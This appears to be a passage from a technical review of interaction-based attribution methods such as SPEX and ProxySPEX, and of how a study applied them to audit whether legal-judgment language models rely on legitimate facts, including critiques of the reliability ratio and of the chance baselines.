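Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, handles inputs with about 1,000 parts. It first rewrites the scores as a Fourier transform, a sum of terms that switch between plus and minus as phrases appear or disappear. For the two-phrase example, the sum starts from the average score, 1.125. It adds 0.875 if a is visible and subtracts it if a is hidden, and does the same with 0.625 for b. It then adds 0.375 if a and b are both visible or both hidden, and subtracts it if only one is visible. This sum reproduces all four scores. An auditor can convert the last term to the pair's AND effect, 1.5, by multiplying 0.375 by four.

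Switching to Fourier terms keeps small errors in the scores small, whereas AND effects can amplify them. The regular structure of the Fourier terms also helps in choosing which masked inputs to test.

SPEX arranges the tests so that each result is a sum of many Fourier terms. Because only a few terms are large, many of these sums contain just one large term. SPEX then repeats the tests with certain phrases switched between visible and hidden. A term changes sign if an odd number of its phrases have switched, so the sign changes show which phrases the term contains. Kang and colleagues take the switching patterns from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel. SPEX can therefore identify the phrases even when noise makes some of the signs wrong. It then subtracts each term it finds from the other sums, which reveals more terms.

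For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five inputs, while testing every combination would take about 10³⁰ runs. In one test, Kang and colleagues gave a model 128 sentences from Wikipedia and a question whose answer depended on three of them. The most important three-way interaction SPEX found was among those three sentences, which human annotators had also marked.

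Kang and colleagues hide words with a standard placeholder token instead of a trained vector, so they do not need access to the model's embeddings. They could therefore study OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, which left no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Single-word attribution traced the error mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among the two mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

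Even 20,000 runs per input take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity, which is that when a large set of parts of an input interacted strongly, the smaller sets inside it usually did too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one part from one of the strongest interactions were also among the strongest.

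ProxySPEX runs the language model on a random sample of masked inputs, then trains gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict the model's scores. These trees are good at finding interactions that build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier terms directly from the trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set. The experiments used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masked inputs, where n is the number of parts, which would be about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 phrases.

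SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX does worse if strong interactions among several phrases aren't accompanied by strong ones among subsets of the same phrases. A legal rule that requires two facts together does not by itself cause this second problem, because the Fourier expansion of a pure AND interaction also includes single-phrase terms. A harder case would be a fact that raises the score when another fact is present and lowers it equally when the other is absent, since neither fact then has any effect on average.

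Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting Fourier terms into either AND or OR effects, but each formula assigns the whole score to one form, like the pure lists in the two-phrase example. An auditor who wanted the sparsest mixture would still have to divide the score between the two forms. The original procedure does this by adjusting one number for every masked version of the input, which is impossible with 100 phrases. ProxySPEX therefore makes it possible to test long inputs but does not reproduce the whole legal audit at that length. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how interactions change during further training, still describes exact extraction as computationally demanding and names SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to approximate it.

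Other recent work reduces the cost of attribution, not of finding interactions. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a cheaper language model to pick out the passages in a long document that seem to matter, then tests only those on the model under study. On CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts, the common attribution method LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to results from masked text, scored 0 on a measure of how much the output changes when its highest-ranked words are removed. With GPT-4o as the model under study, Focus-LIME scored 0.481 when a cheaper model did the narrowing and 0.489 without one, so using the cheaper model lowered the score only slightly. An auditor could narrow a long contract or case file in the same way to choose phrases before extracting interactions.

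*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a way to analyze many documents with fewer queries to the original model. It uses 20,000 queries to train a separate model that predicts how much each sentence matters, and then needs no more. LIME needed 1,000 queries per prompt in the same comparison, so the new method used fewer in total after 20 prompts. Exhaustively auditing 20 ten-phrase cases also takes about 20,000 queries. However, the separate model predicts the original model's response to a new case from earlier ones instead of measuring it, as an exhaustive audit does, so it could miss an unusual error in that case.

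## Testing whether the extracted interactions describe the model

For each masked version of a case, the active AND and OR effects add up exactly to the model's score. This follows from the formulas used to compute the effects, and it would hold even if the 1,024 scores were random numbers. Chen and colleagues call the exact fit the universal matching property and treat it as a partial guarantee that the model uses these patterns, but the claim that the interactions describe the model needs other evidence.

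### Why the interactions always fit

The universal matching theorem states that, for every set T of visible phrases:

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ I_AND(S) + Σ I_OR(S)

The first sum covers every non-empty set S whose phrases are all visible. The second covers every set with at least one visible phrase.

An example with three visible phrases, a, b and c, shows why this works for AND effects. There are eight effects, counting v(∅) as the effect of the empty set, and each is a sum of scores with plus and minus signs. When all eight are added, v(a) cancels because it has a plus sign in the effects of {a} and {a, b, c} and a minus sign in those of {a, b} and {a, c}. Every other score cancels in the same way except v(a, b, c), which appears only once. The proof for OR effects is similar, with the visible and hidden states swapped.

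The AND formula therefore converts 1,024 scores into 1,024 effects, and adding the relevant effects recovers each score. Like a change of units, this conversion adds no information. Fourier terms are another way to rewrite the same scores.

How simple the result looks depends on the type of interaction used. Suppose a score is 1 when an odd number of ten phrases is visible and −1 when the number is even. A single Fourier term captures this rule, but a list of AND interactions needs 1,023 effects, with strengths from 2 for single phrases to 1,024 for the full set. If the score instead rises by 1 only when all ten phrases are visible, one AND effect captures the rule, but a list of OR interactions needs 1,023.

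The method's developers acknowledge the problem. Chen, Lou and colleagues write that the matching property is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concedes that a simple model can match a network's output without using the same inference patterns. It also says that a network can behave as if it contained an AND relationship without having a neuron for it, so finding the responsible components would take interventions inside the network.

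Chen and colleagues also plot the summed interactions against the legal models' scores, and the two match. If the sums include every interaction, the match only checks the arithmetic. A close match using only the salient interactions would be informative, but Chen and colleagues give no error figure for that smaller set.

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raised the possibility that the effects of the extracted interactions are "just a mathematical transformation". They reasoned that if a network has learned certain patterns, a few interactions should account for most of its score on any one input. The same interactions should also appear for other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task, and should usually push the score in the same direction.

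### When a few interactions are enough

A random table of scores would usually produce many sizeable effects, so finding only a few is evidence of some regularity. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that AND interactions are sparse under three conditions:

- Interactions above a certain order have no effect.
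- The average score rises, or at least does not fall, as more phrases become visible.
- The average score does not collapse when phrases are hidden. If the gain is the score minus v(∅), the average gain with m′ visible phrases must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average gain with m visible phrases, where m′ is the smaller number and p is a constant.

With p = 1, for example, showing the model half the phrases must produce at least half the full gain on average, and with p = 1.5, at least 35%. Under these conditions, the possible number of salient interactions grows roughly as a power of the number of phrases, while the number of candidates doubles with each additional phrase.

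Ren, Gao and colleagues tested this on three language models with up to seven billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. The models averaged 29 to 51 salient interactions out of 1,024, well below the proof's average limits of 184 to 293. Sentences that failed the second condition had more, but the average was still only 43 to 80.

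Chen and colleagues cite this proof for the legal audit but do not report testing its conditions on legal cases. The second condition could fail when a fact points to a different charge. In the shovel case, "death" has an effect of −1.04 on SaulLM's score for assault, although the average score could still rise as other phrases appear. The third condition may be harder to meet because the lawyers chose phrases whose joint removal would change the judgment. An auditor can check both conditions without running the model again by averaging the 1,024 scores for each number of visible phrases.

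A model's interactions can be sparse even if it fails one of the proof's conditions. Suppose a model applied the Dutch tort rule strictly, and five of the ten phrases each established a different one of the rule's five conditions. The score would rise only when all five of those phrases were visible. With only four of the ten phrases visible, the average gain would be zero, which violates the proof's third condition for every value of p. The proof therefore doesn't cover such a model, even though it would have just one AND interaction.

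The proof's limit is also looser when positive and negative effects cancel, because it is inversely proportional to the share of interaction strength that remains. For Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the strength cancelled on human rights cases. They measured this across all orders together, while the proof treats each order separately. If the cancellation were similar within each order, the limit would be about 57 times higher than without cancellation, which is probably too high to exclude anything in a ten-phrase case.

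The remaining evidence is the direct observation that about 0.5% of interactions were salient in the legal samples. The extraction procedure produces some of this sparsity. It has two adjustable effects for every score it must match, so it can set about half the effects to zero for any table of scores. It also trains the baseline values to make the interactions sparser. Still, 0.5% is far below half, which suggests that the scores follow fairly simple patterns.

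An auditor could estimate how much of the sparsity comes from the extraction procedure by shuffling the 1,024 scores among the masked versions and dividing them between AND and OR interactions again. If the shuffled scores gave nearly as few salient interactions as the real ones, the sparsity would be no evidence about the model.

Sparsity, even if real, supports only the claim that a model's score depends on the phrases in a fairly simple way. It does not show that the model uses AND and OR interactions, because other descriptions of that dependence may be equally short. For example, SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, works because networks' scores are also sparse when written as Fourier terms.

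### Whether interactions recur

Li and Zhang looked for recurring interactions in small networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. For inputs of the same category, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered at least 60–80% of the salient ones. An interaction that was salient for several inputs pushed the score in the same direction more than 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an even split.

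When two networks were trained for the same task, between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other. The overlap was higher for stronger interactions. Randomly chosen sets of the same size overlapped by less than 5%.

To check that these measures respond to what a network has learned, Li and Zhang trained networks on data with wrong labels or added noise. Recurrence and consistency of direction both fell. This is good evidence that the interactions reflect regularities in the networks' behaviour, but weaker evidence that the networks compute with AND and OR patterns, because if two networks give similar scores on the same masked inputs, any fixed way of rewriting those scores will tend to produce similar lists.

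Recurrence is also harder to define for legal text. In one of Li and Zhang's tasks, the inputs were the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board, so an interaction between two squares had the same meaning in every game. The phrases differ from one legal case to the next, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model's judgments regularly depend on a co-defendant's weapon would first have to group "with a shovel" with similar phrases in other cases.

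Chen, Lou and colleagues found that different language models were more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones. Much of this overlap came from their extraction method, which rewards shared interactions. When they extracted interactions from two BERT models using sparsity alone, as in the legal audit, the overlap was much lower.

The legal audit offers a little evidence that interactions recur across models. In the shovel case, "bit" and "slightly injured" raised the score that SaulLM and BAI-Law each gave to its own charge, and "death" lowered it. This agreement is notable because the two models read the case in different languages. But it covers a few strong effects in one case, and is little evidence that the weaker interactions, which also count towards the reliability ratio, recur too.

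### Masked text and baseline values

Masking can change a score just because the input has become unusual. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adds that a mask token indicates that something is hidden, so a model might respond to the token itself.

Two studies of masking support this worry. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing words and found that, with all five, the altered inputs were much more foreign to ordinary models than to models trained on such inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that text with masked or erased words often fell outside the normal range of inputs for an instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma. The same was true when the researchers left the text intact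 but blocked the model's attention to some words. When another model rewrote the words into fluent text, the results stayed within the normal range.

Neither study tested the trained baseline vectors that the legal audit uses. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) introduced the method for training them in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, where they also reply to this kind of objection. They argue that a baseline can look strange to a person without creating strange features in the network, and that it should be judged by whether it removes every interaction involving the hidden input without creating new ones.

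They illustrate the danger of a wrong baseline with the function (p − 2)(q − 3), where the actual inputs are p = 3 and q = 4. The correct baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, because either one makes the function zero. Using 1 as the baseline for both inputs gives quite different results:

| Visible inputs | Score with correct baselines | Score with wrong baselines |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 |
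| p | 0 | −2 |
| q | 0 | −1 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 |

With the correct baselines, the only effect is an AND interaction of 1 for the pair. With the wrong ones, the effects are −4 for p, −3 for q and 6 for the pair. Each list perfectly fits the scores computed with its baselines. A poor baseline in a legal audit could similarly create effects for phrases that do not influence the model on ordinary text.

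Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested their trained baselines on two image collections by measuring the ratio of the effects that remained or newly appeared after masking to the original effects, where lower is better. The ratios were 0.22 and 0.12 with trained baselines, compared with 1.17 and 0.66 with zeros. The trained baselines did well, but they were trained for much the same thing that the ratio measures. Language models also have no known correct baseline to compare with.

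An auditor can check for masking problems by reading the model's most likely words for heavily masked versions of a case. If those words are no longer charges, the score partly measures how masking disrupts the model. The auditor should also repeat the extraction with several other baselines, such as an average embedding or a neutral placeholder, and once with the phrases deleted. If "with a shovel" raises the score under only one of these methods, the effect probably comes from the masking.

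### Choosing phrases and dividing the score

The effects also depend on how words are grouped into phrases. In the shovel case, SaulLM's single-phrase AND effects include 0.93 for "with a shovel", 0.19 for "injuring" and −1.04 for "death". If an auditor treated these words as one phrase, the three effects would add up to about 0.08, before counting any joint effects. Bob's attack could then seem to have almost no influence on Andy's charge, even though parts of it had strong effects in opposite directions.

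Facts outside the chosen ten also affect the measured interactions, because they stay visible in every version. If a fact c is always visible, the measured AND effect of a phrase a becomes I(a) + I(a, c), which includes their joint effect. An auditor can test how much this matters by keeping the phrase of interest, swapping some of the other nine for facts outside the ten, and repeating the extraction. Splitting long phrases and merging short ones would show whether the result depends on where the auditor drew the phrase boundaries.

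The division between AND and OR also adds uncertainty, as the two runs on BERT showed. An auditor can measure this uncertainty by repeating the optimisation from different starting values. Chen and colleagues report no such repeats for the legal cases, so it is unclear how much a reliability ratio such as SaulLM's 41.5% in the shovel case would vary between runs.

Some conclusions do not depend on how the optimisation divides the scores into interaction effects. Of the 1,024 versions of the shovel case, 512 show "with a shovel", and each can be paired with a version that is identical except that the phrase is hidden. Comparing the scores within these 512 pairs shows how often the phrase raises the score and by how much, though the result still depends on the baseline. If the phrase raises the score in nearly every pair, the auditor can be more confident in that finding than in any single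 interaction effect.

### Predicting the score on real text

The most direct check is to remove a fact by rewriting the case as ordinary text. An auditor could leave out the shovel, writing "Bob hit Charlie, injuring Charlie and causing Charlie's death", and have the model score the same charge for Andy. The full list of interactions predicts the score that the model gave when "with a shovel" was masked. If the edited case scores very differently, masking the phrase did not have the same effect as leaving the fact out. The auditor can also make the prediction from only the salient interactions, to test whether the short list is good enough.

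A single edit is weak evidence because it can change a sentence's length or emphasis as well as its facts. The auditor should write down the predictions first, then remove the same fact with several different edits. For comparison, the auditor can also paraphrase the sentence while keeping the fact, such as by changing "with a shovel" to "using a shovel". This should leave the score almost unchanged, and the size of any change shows how much of the effect could come from wording alone.

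*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* tests an attribution method's ranking of words by changing the highest-ranked words and measuring how much of the text has to change before the model's answer flips. An auditor could do the same with the phrases in the strongest interactions, then compare the result with editing phrases in random order. If the interactions identify what the charge depends on, the charge should change after fewer edits than it does with random editing.

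Chen and colleagues replaced the robbery victim's occupation, which sometimes changed SaulLM's answer. These swaps show that the occupation matters on ordinary, unmasked text. But the researchers extracted a new set of interactions after each swap and did not test whether an earlier set could predict the new score. A fair test would use a version of the case that mentions no occupation, because masking only hides the old occupation, while a swap also introduces a new one.

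## Scoring the interactions against the experts' labels

Chen and colleagues use the experts' labels to divide each interaction effect into a legitimate and an illegitimate part. The audit's main number is the reliability ratio, which is the legitimate share of the total strength.

### The scoring rules

An AND effect is legitimate if its phrases include at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. Otherwise, the whole effect is illegitimate. In the shovel case, an AND interaction between "bit" and "slightly injured" would be legitimate, and so would one between "bit" and "morning". Adding "with a shovel" to either would make the whole effect illegitimate. An interaction between "morning" and "had an argument" is illegitimate because neither phrase is relevant.

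For an OR effect, Chen and colleagues give each phrase an equal share and count the relevant phrases' shares as legitimate:

legitimate part of I_OR(S) = (number of relevant phrases in S / |S|) · I_OR(S)

If "bit" and "with a shovel" had an OR effect of 0.4, then 0.2 would be legitimate and 0.2 illegitimate.

The two rules differ because an AND effect needs every phrase in its set, while a relevant phrase can trigger an OR effect by itself. This explains why one forbidden phrase makes an AND effect illegitimate, but not why an irrelevant phrase is allowed, since hiding that phrase also removes the effect. In the robbery case, SaulLM has an AND effect of 0.22 for "a judge", "a day's work" and "belongings" together. The whole effect counts as legitimate because "belongings" is relevant, even though Chen and colleagues use this case to look for occupational bias.

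The OR rule is also debatable. When the whole case is visible, "bit" is enough to keep the OR effect active, so hiding "with a shovel" would not change it, yet half of the effect still counts against the model. That is fair if the auditor wants to know whether the model would accept Bob's shovel as a substitute for Andy's bite, but less fair if the auditor wants to know what the score for the full case depends on.

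The ratio adds up the strengths:

reliability ratio = Σ |legitimate part of each effect| / Σ |effect|

Both sums cover only the salient interactions, so the ratio leaves out the weaker ones, which can hold most of the total strength.

The ratio also doesn't measure the direction of an effect. If "bit" lowered the score for assault, the effect would still count as legitimate, even though the model would be treating a bite as a reason against the charge.

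### How the ratio depends on the division between AND and OR

Suppose that, in the earlier two-phrase example, a is relevant and b is forbidden. Three lists of interactions reproduce that example's scores exactly, but they give different ratios:

| List | Effects | Total strength | Legitimate strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | a: 1; b: 0.5; a and b: 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| OR only | a: 2.5; b: 2; a or b: −1.5 | 6 | 2.5 + 0.75 | 54% |
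| Mixed | a: 0.5; a and b: 2; a or b: 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.25 | 25% |

The extraction procedure could return either the AND list or the mixed one, since both have the minimum strength of 3. The same model, judging the same case with the same labels, could therefore get either 33% or 25%.

The label on b matters even more. If b were labeled irrelevant instead of forbidden, the ratio would rise from 33% to 83% for the AND list and from 25% to 92% for the mixed list, but stay at 54% for the OR list. The text of the shovel case leaves unclear whether Andy and Bob acted together, and the answer could change the ratio this much without any change in the model.

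An auditor can avoid the dependence on AND and OR by using Shapley values, which are 1.75 for a and 1.25 for b in all three lists. The relevant phrase, a, therefore always has 58% of the total. Shapley values hide joint effects, so they cannot replace the ratio, but reporting both would show how much of a low ratio comes from how the auditor divided the score.

### Results for four models

Chen and colleagues tested two general-purpose models and two legal ones. The general-purpose models were Qwen2.5-14B, a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. The legal models were SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B.

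The cases came from five collections, 100 from each. Three are Chinese: CAIL2018, LeCaRD (built for finding similar cases) and LEVEN (built for detecting events in legal texts). The two English-language collections are a crime task from LegalBench and the human rights cases in LexGLUE. Both general-purpose models judged cases from all five collections, while BAI-Law judged only the Chinese cases and SaulLM only the English-language ones.

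Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the four models had enough legitimate effects, and that "over half of interactions" were unreasonable or incorrect justifications. They show the ratios in a bar chart without printed values, so the differences between models are hard to state precisely.

Their wording suggests a count of interactions, but the ratio measures strength. A model with one legitimate effect of 3 and five illegitimate effects of 0.2 would have a ratio of 75%, although five of its six interactions were illegitimate. If the finding rests on the ratio, as it appears to, it means that illegitimate effects made up more than half of the salient strength. It doesn't show how many judgments were wrong, or whether removing the illegitimate phrases would change them.

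Chen and colleagues say that current models rely on too many bad interactions to be compared meaningfully by this ratio. They describe their aim as a warning and do not offer the ratio as a benchmark for ranking models.

### What ratio chance would give

Whether a ratio below 50% is a poor result depends on what a model would score if its effects were unrelated to the labels. Chen and colleagues do not give this baseline, but readers can calculate it from the scoring rules and the number of phrases with each label.

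The shovel case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases. If every phrase had the same effect on its own and there were no other interactions, the ratio would be 4/10, or 40%. If instead all 45 pairs had equal AND effects, the ratio would be 14/45, or 31%, because only 14 pairs contain at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones.

The robbery case has three relevant and seven irrelevant phrases. Equal single-phrase effects give 30%. Of the 45 pairs, 21 contain only irrelevant phrases, so the other 24 are legitimate, and equal pair effects give 53%. The same calculation works for larger sets and for the punch case:

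| Case | Relevant / irrelevant / forbidden | Single phrases, or OR effects of any order | AND effects of two phrases | AND effects of three phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 4 / 2 / 4 | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| Punch | 4 / 6 / 0 | 40% | 67% | 83% |
| Robbery | 3 / 7 / 0 | 30% | 53% | 71% |

If all 1,023 possible AND interactions had equal effects, the ratio would be 6% in the shovel case, 94% in the punch case and 88% in the robbery case. These baselines differ because a larger set of phrases is more likely to contain a forbidden phrase, which makes its AND effect illegitimate. It is also more likely to contain a relevant phrase, which makes the effect legitimate if the set has no forbidden phrase. So a higher ratio in the robbery case than in the shovel case does not by itself show that the model reasoned better about the robbery.

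An auditor can calculate the exact chance baseline for a case without running the model again, by keeping the extracted interactions fixed and averaging the ratio over every possible assignment of the labels to the phrases. There are 3,150 ways to assign the shovel case's labels to its ten phrases, 210 for the punch case and 120 for the robbery case. The share of assignments with a ratio at least as high as the real one is the probability of getting such a ratio by randomly assigning the labels.

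For SaulLM in the shovel case, the ratio of 41.5% is barely above the 40% expected from single phrases, so it is weak evidence that the model favoured the relevant ones. For the five collections, Chen and colleagues do not report how many phrases had each label, so readers cannot calculate the chance level. A ratio under 50% could still be well above chance. For example, if three of ten phrases were relevant and there were only single-phrase effects, a ratio of 50% would mean that the relevant phrases were on average 2.3 times as strong as the others.

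Beating chance is a low standard for a legal judgment, though. If Bob acted alone, the shovel should have no influence on Andy's charge, and a model that gives it half the usual weight is still wrong. The baseline helps an auditor compare cases and tell whether a model distinguishes relevant phrases from others at all.

Chen and colleagues suggest giving extra weight in training to cases that a model judges correctly but with a low ratio, to make the model repair its reasoning. Without a correction for chance, this would tend to favour cases with many forbidden phrases, however well the model handled them.

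### Effects that cancel out

Some interactions raise the score for the charge and others lower it. Chen and colleagues measure how much of the strength cancels out:

cancellation = 1 − (|Σ I_AND| + |Σ I_OR|) / (Σ |I_AND| + Σ |I_OR|)

The result is 0% if the effects within each form (AND or OR) all point in one direction, and 100% if the positive and negative effects within each form balance.

| Collection | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek | BAI-Law | SaulLM |
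|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 78% | 82% | 63% | – |
| LeCaRD | 79% | 66% | 85% | – |
| LEVEN | 78% | 78% | 84% | – |
| LegalBench | 75% | 83% | – | 77% |
| LexGLUE | 98% | 96% | – | 30% |

Fourteen of the 15 values are between 63% and 98%. Chen and colleagues interpret the cancellation as ambiguity in the models' judgments, and add that more reliable large models usually have less of it. The table does not support the second claim. The smallest model, SaulLM, has by far the lowest value, and on the Chinese collections the averages for the other three models are all between 75% and 78%.

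They do not explain the gap on LexGLUE. The poor fit between the one-word prompt and human rights cases may have contributed. If a model's answer depended little on the facts, the chosen phrases might raise and lower its score with little net effect. But that would not explain SaulLM's 30%.

Like the reliability ratio, cancellation depends on how the score is divided. In the two-phrase example, it is 0% for the AND list and 50% for the OR list. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, use a slightly different measure that adds the AND and OR effects together before comparing them with the total strength. With every interaction included, that sum is always v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full case minus the score of the fully masked case. Only the total strength can vary, and the extraction procedure already minimises it. This makes the newer measure easier to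 interpret.

Even so, a model that applies the law correctly can show high cancellation. Suppose a statute applies when any two of four circumstances are present, and a model follows it perfectly, scoring 1 if at least two are visible and 0 otherwise. The sparsest list for this rule has an OR effect of 1 for each of the four sets of three circumstances, and −3 for all four together. The strengths add up to 7 and the effects to 1, so 86% cancels under either measure. Negative effects can also reflect good legal reasoning, since a fact that points to a different charge should lower the score.

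Lou and colleagues provide better evidence that some cancelling interactions are noise. They compared 15 open models in pairs, using financial and general texts, and looked for interactions that both models had with the same sign. Each pair shared only 2 to 22 interactions per prediction, while 58 to 78 were specific to one model. The shared ones were stronger, involved fewer words and cancelled less.

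If legal models have similar noise, a low ratio may partly reflect noise rather than bad reasons. Noise is unrelated to the labels, so it would pull the ratio toward the chance level. High-order noise would lower the ratio in the shovel case and raise it in the other two. An auditor could recalculate the ratio using only the interactions shared by two models that judged the same collections, such as Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. This would remove unstable effects but not shared mistakes, such as the influence of "death" on both legal models in the shovel case.

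### Why most interactions involve few phrases

Chen and colleagues also added up the strength of the interactions at each order, which is the number of phrases in an interaction. They report results for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek on two collections each. Low orders dominated in all four cases, both among all interactions and among the legitimate ones alone. If all interactions were equally strong, the middle orders would have had far higher totals, because ten phrases form only ten single-phrase sets but 252 sets of five.

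They conclude that the models predict the charge from local patterns instead of analysing all the facts together, much like a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. The audit cannot establish this because it never masks the names Andy and Bob in the shovel case, so it would record a correct connection between "bit" and Andy as an effect of "bit" alone. The measured order can therefore be lower than the number of facts the model combined.

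An auditor could test for a bag-of-words model more directly by swapping the names in the account, so that Bob chases and bites Charlie and Andy kills Charlie with the shovel, then scoring "assault" for Andy again. The words and their counts would be almost the same, so a bag-of-words model would give almost the same score, while a model that tracks who did what should give a clearly different one.

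Low-order interactions are also sometimes appropriate. A bite can justify an assault charge on its own, without the time of day or the argument. Robbery calls for an interaction between the threat and the taking, and the Dutch tort rule may call for an interaction among five phrases. An auditor should therefore compare each interaction's order with the number of facts that the law requires together, but the published totals do not allow this comparison.

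Other work from the same research group treats low-order interactions as a good sign. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracked interactions during fine-tuning, including the training of two Qwen2.5 models on legal data. Early training mostly removed high-order interactions that cancelled each other out. The surviving interactions were mainly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their total strength came from interactions also found in a different model. The legal audit's own appendix describes high-order interactions as specific to one model and poor at generalising, which makes it hard to count their scarcity as a flaw.

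Low-order interactions do not exclude complex ones either, since Butler and colleagues usually found the two together.

### Whether this challenges long-chain reasoning

Chen and colleagues go further and say that the preference for low orders challenges the assumption that language models can do long-chain reasoning. That term usually means writing out many intermediate steps before answering, but the audit's prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so the models could not write any. This matters most for the DeepSeek model, which had been trained to write such steps.

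Later work suggests that a model makes little use of such training when it answers immediately. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, which shares its corresponding author with the legal audit, lists as a limitation that interactions for a single predicted token may not fully capture multi-step reasoning. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) describes an experiment with Kev, a model that gives its decision without writing anything first. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger Kev, each once from the base version of Qwen3.5 and once from a version that had already learned to reason before answering. On a set of realistic tasks, the smaller Kev scored 87.2% when trained from the base version and 87.4% from the reasoning version, and the larger one scored 90.1% from both. They concluded that a model uses its learned reasoning when it generates text, but not when it answers in one pass.

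Writing out the steps can make a model much more accurate when a problem has several linked conditions. *Large Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a delayed first flight that makes a passenger arrive 90 minutes late, which in turn gives the passenger a right to free rebooking. On such problems, written reasoning raised the accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter model by 31 percentage points. Larger models gained less because they already solved most of these problems in one pass. Immediate answers can therefore involve some chaining of conditions and are still worth auditing, but the audit's result applies only to immediate answers.

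The benefit of reasoning before answering also depends on the task and the model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 78.4% to 88.6% on logic problems when it reasoned first, but fell from 87.0% to 86.4% on social ones.

Results on legal tasks are mixed too. *GLARE* (2025) reports that two models trained for long reasoning, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, predicted legal judgments better than other models, and concludes that the task needs several steps of reasoning. But differences in the models' size or other training could explain part of the gap. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning. On CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice legal test, seven of nine models scored significantly worse with written reasoning, by 8.8 to 37.2 percentage points, while Claude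 3.5 Haiku improved by 19.2. The researchers suspect that the weaker models failed to keep to the answer format while reasoning.

To test the claim about long-chain reasoning, an auditor would have to let the model write a new trace for each of the 1,024 masked versions of a case, then score the charge after each trace. Each version would need several traces because they vary from run to run. Reusing the trace from the full case would take much less computation, but that trace would probably repeat the facts, so a model could still read that Andy bit Charlie after the auditor had masked "bit" in the case itself.

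## Wrong reasons found in individual cases

In their example cases, Chen and colleagues look for three kinds of error, in which a model relies on another person's acts, on someone's identity, or on emotive and incidental words. They mostly find these errors where the model chose the correct charge, so the examples don't establish how often the errors are large enough to change a verdict.

### Another person's acts

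In the shovel case, the phrases describing Andy's attack, "bit" and "slightly injured", added 0.33 and 0.47 to SaulLM's score for charging Andy with "assault". The phrase "with a shovel", which describes what Bob did, added 0.93, more than both together, and "death" subtracted 1.04. If the charge were a single token, adding 0.93 would multiply its odds by about 2.5, and subtracting 1.04 would cut them to about a third.

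Chen and colleagues conclude that the model tends to memorise links between charges and striking words, such as weapons, without working out who did what. Two of their cases support this. In BAI-Law, "death" lowered the score for "intentional injury" by 0.43 in the shovel case, where Bob, not the defendant, caused the death. In another case, the defendant's punches killed the victim, and "died" lowered the score for the same charge by 0.39. The effect was almost the same whether or not the defendant had caused the death, although two cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

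BAI-Law's reliability ratio in the shovel case was 44.5%, slightly above SaulLM's 41.5% but close to the 40% expected by chance. In three similar cases, the ratios ranged from 31.9% to 67.8%. In one, Andy steals from Bob, and Bob stabs Andy in anger. The word "stabbed", which describes Bob's act, added 0.30 to BAI-Law's score for charging Andy with theft. In another, Andy defrauds Bob by promising to clear Bob's criminal record. The word "theft", which describes Bob's record, lowered BAI-Law's score for fraud by 0.74, perhaps because it made theft seem a more likely charge.

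Some of these separate effects raise the score and others lower it, so they do not show how much Bob's acts mattered overall. One of the 1,024 masked versions of the shovel case hides only the four forbidden phrases. Comparing its score with that of the full case would measure the phrases' combined influence on Andy's charge. The audit computes both scores, but Chen and colleagues do not report the comparison.

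### The victim's occupation

Chen and colleagues tested the robbery case with five different occupations for the victim. SaulLM answered "Robbery" for three of them and "Not mentioned" for the other two, although the robbery was the same. The table shows AND effects on the score for "Robbery", even where SaulLM answered "Not mentioned". A dash means the published results do not list the effect.

| Victim | SaulLM's answer | Occupation alone | Occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" together | Reliability ratio |
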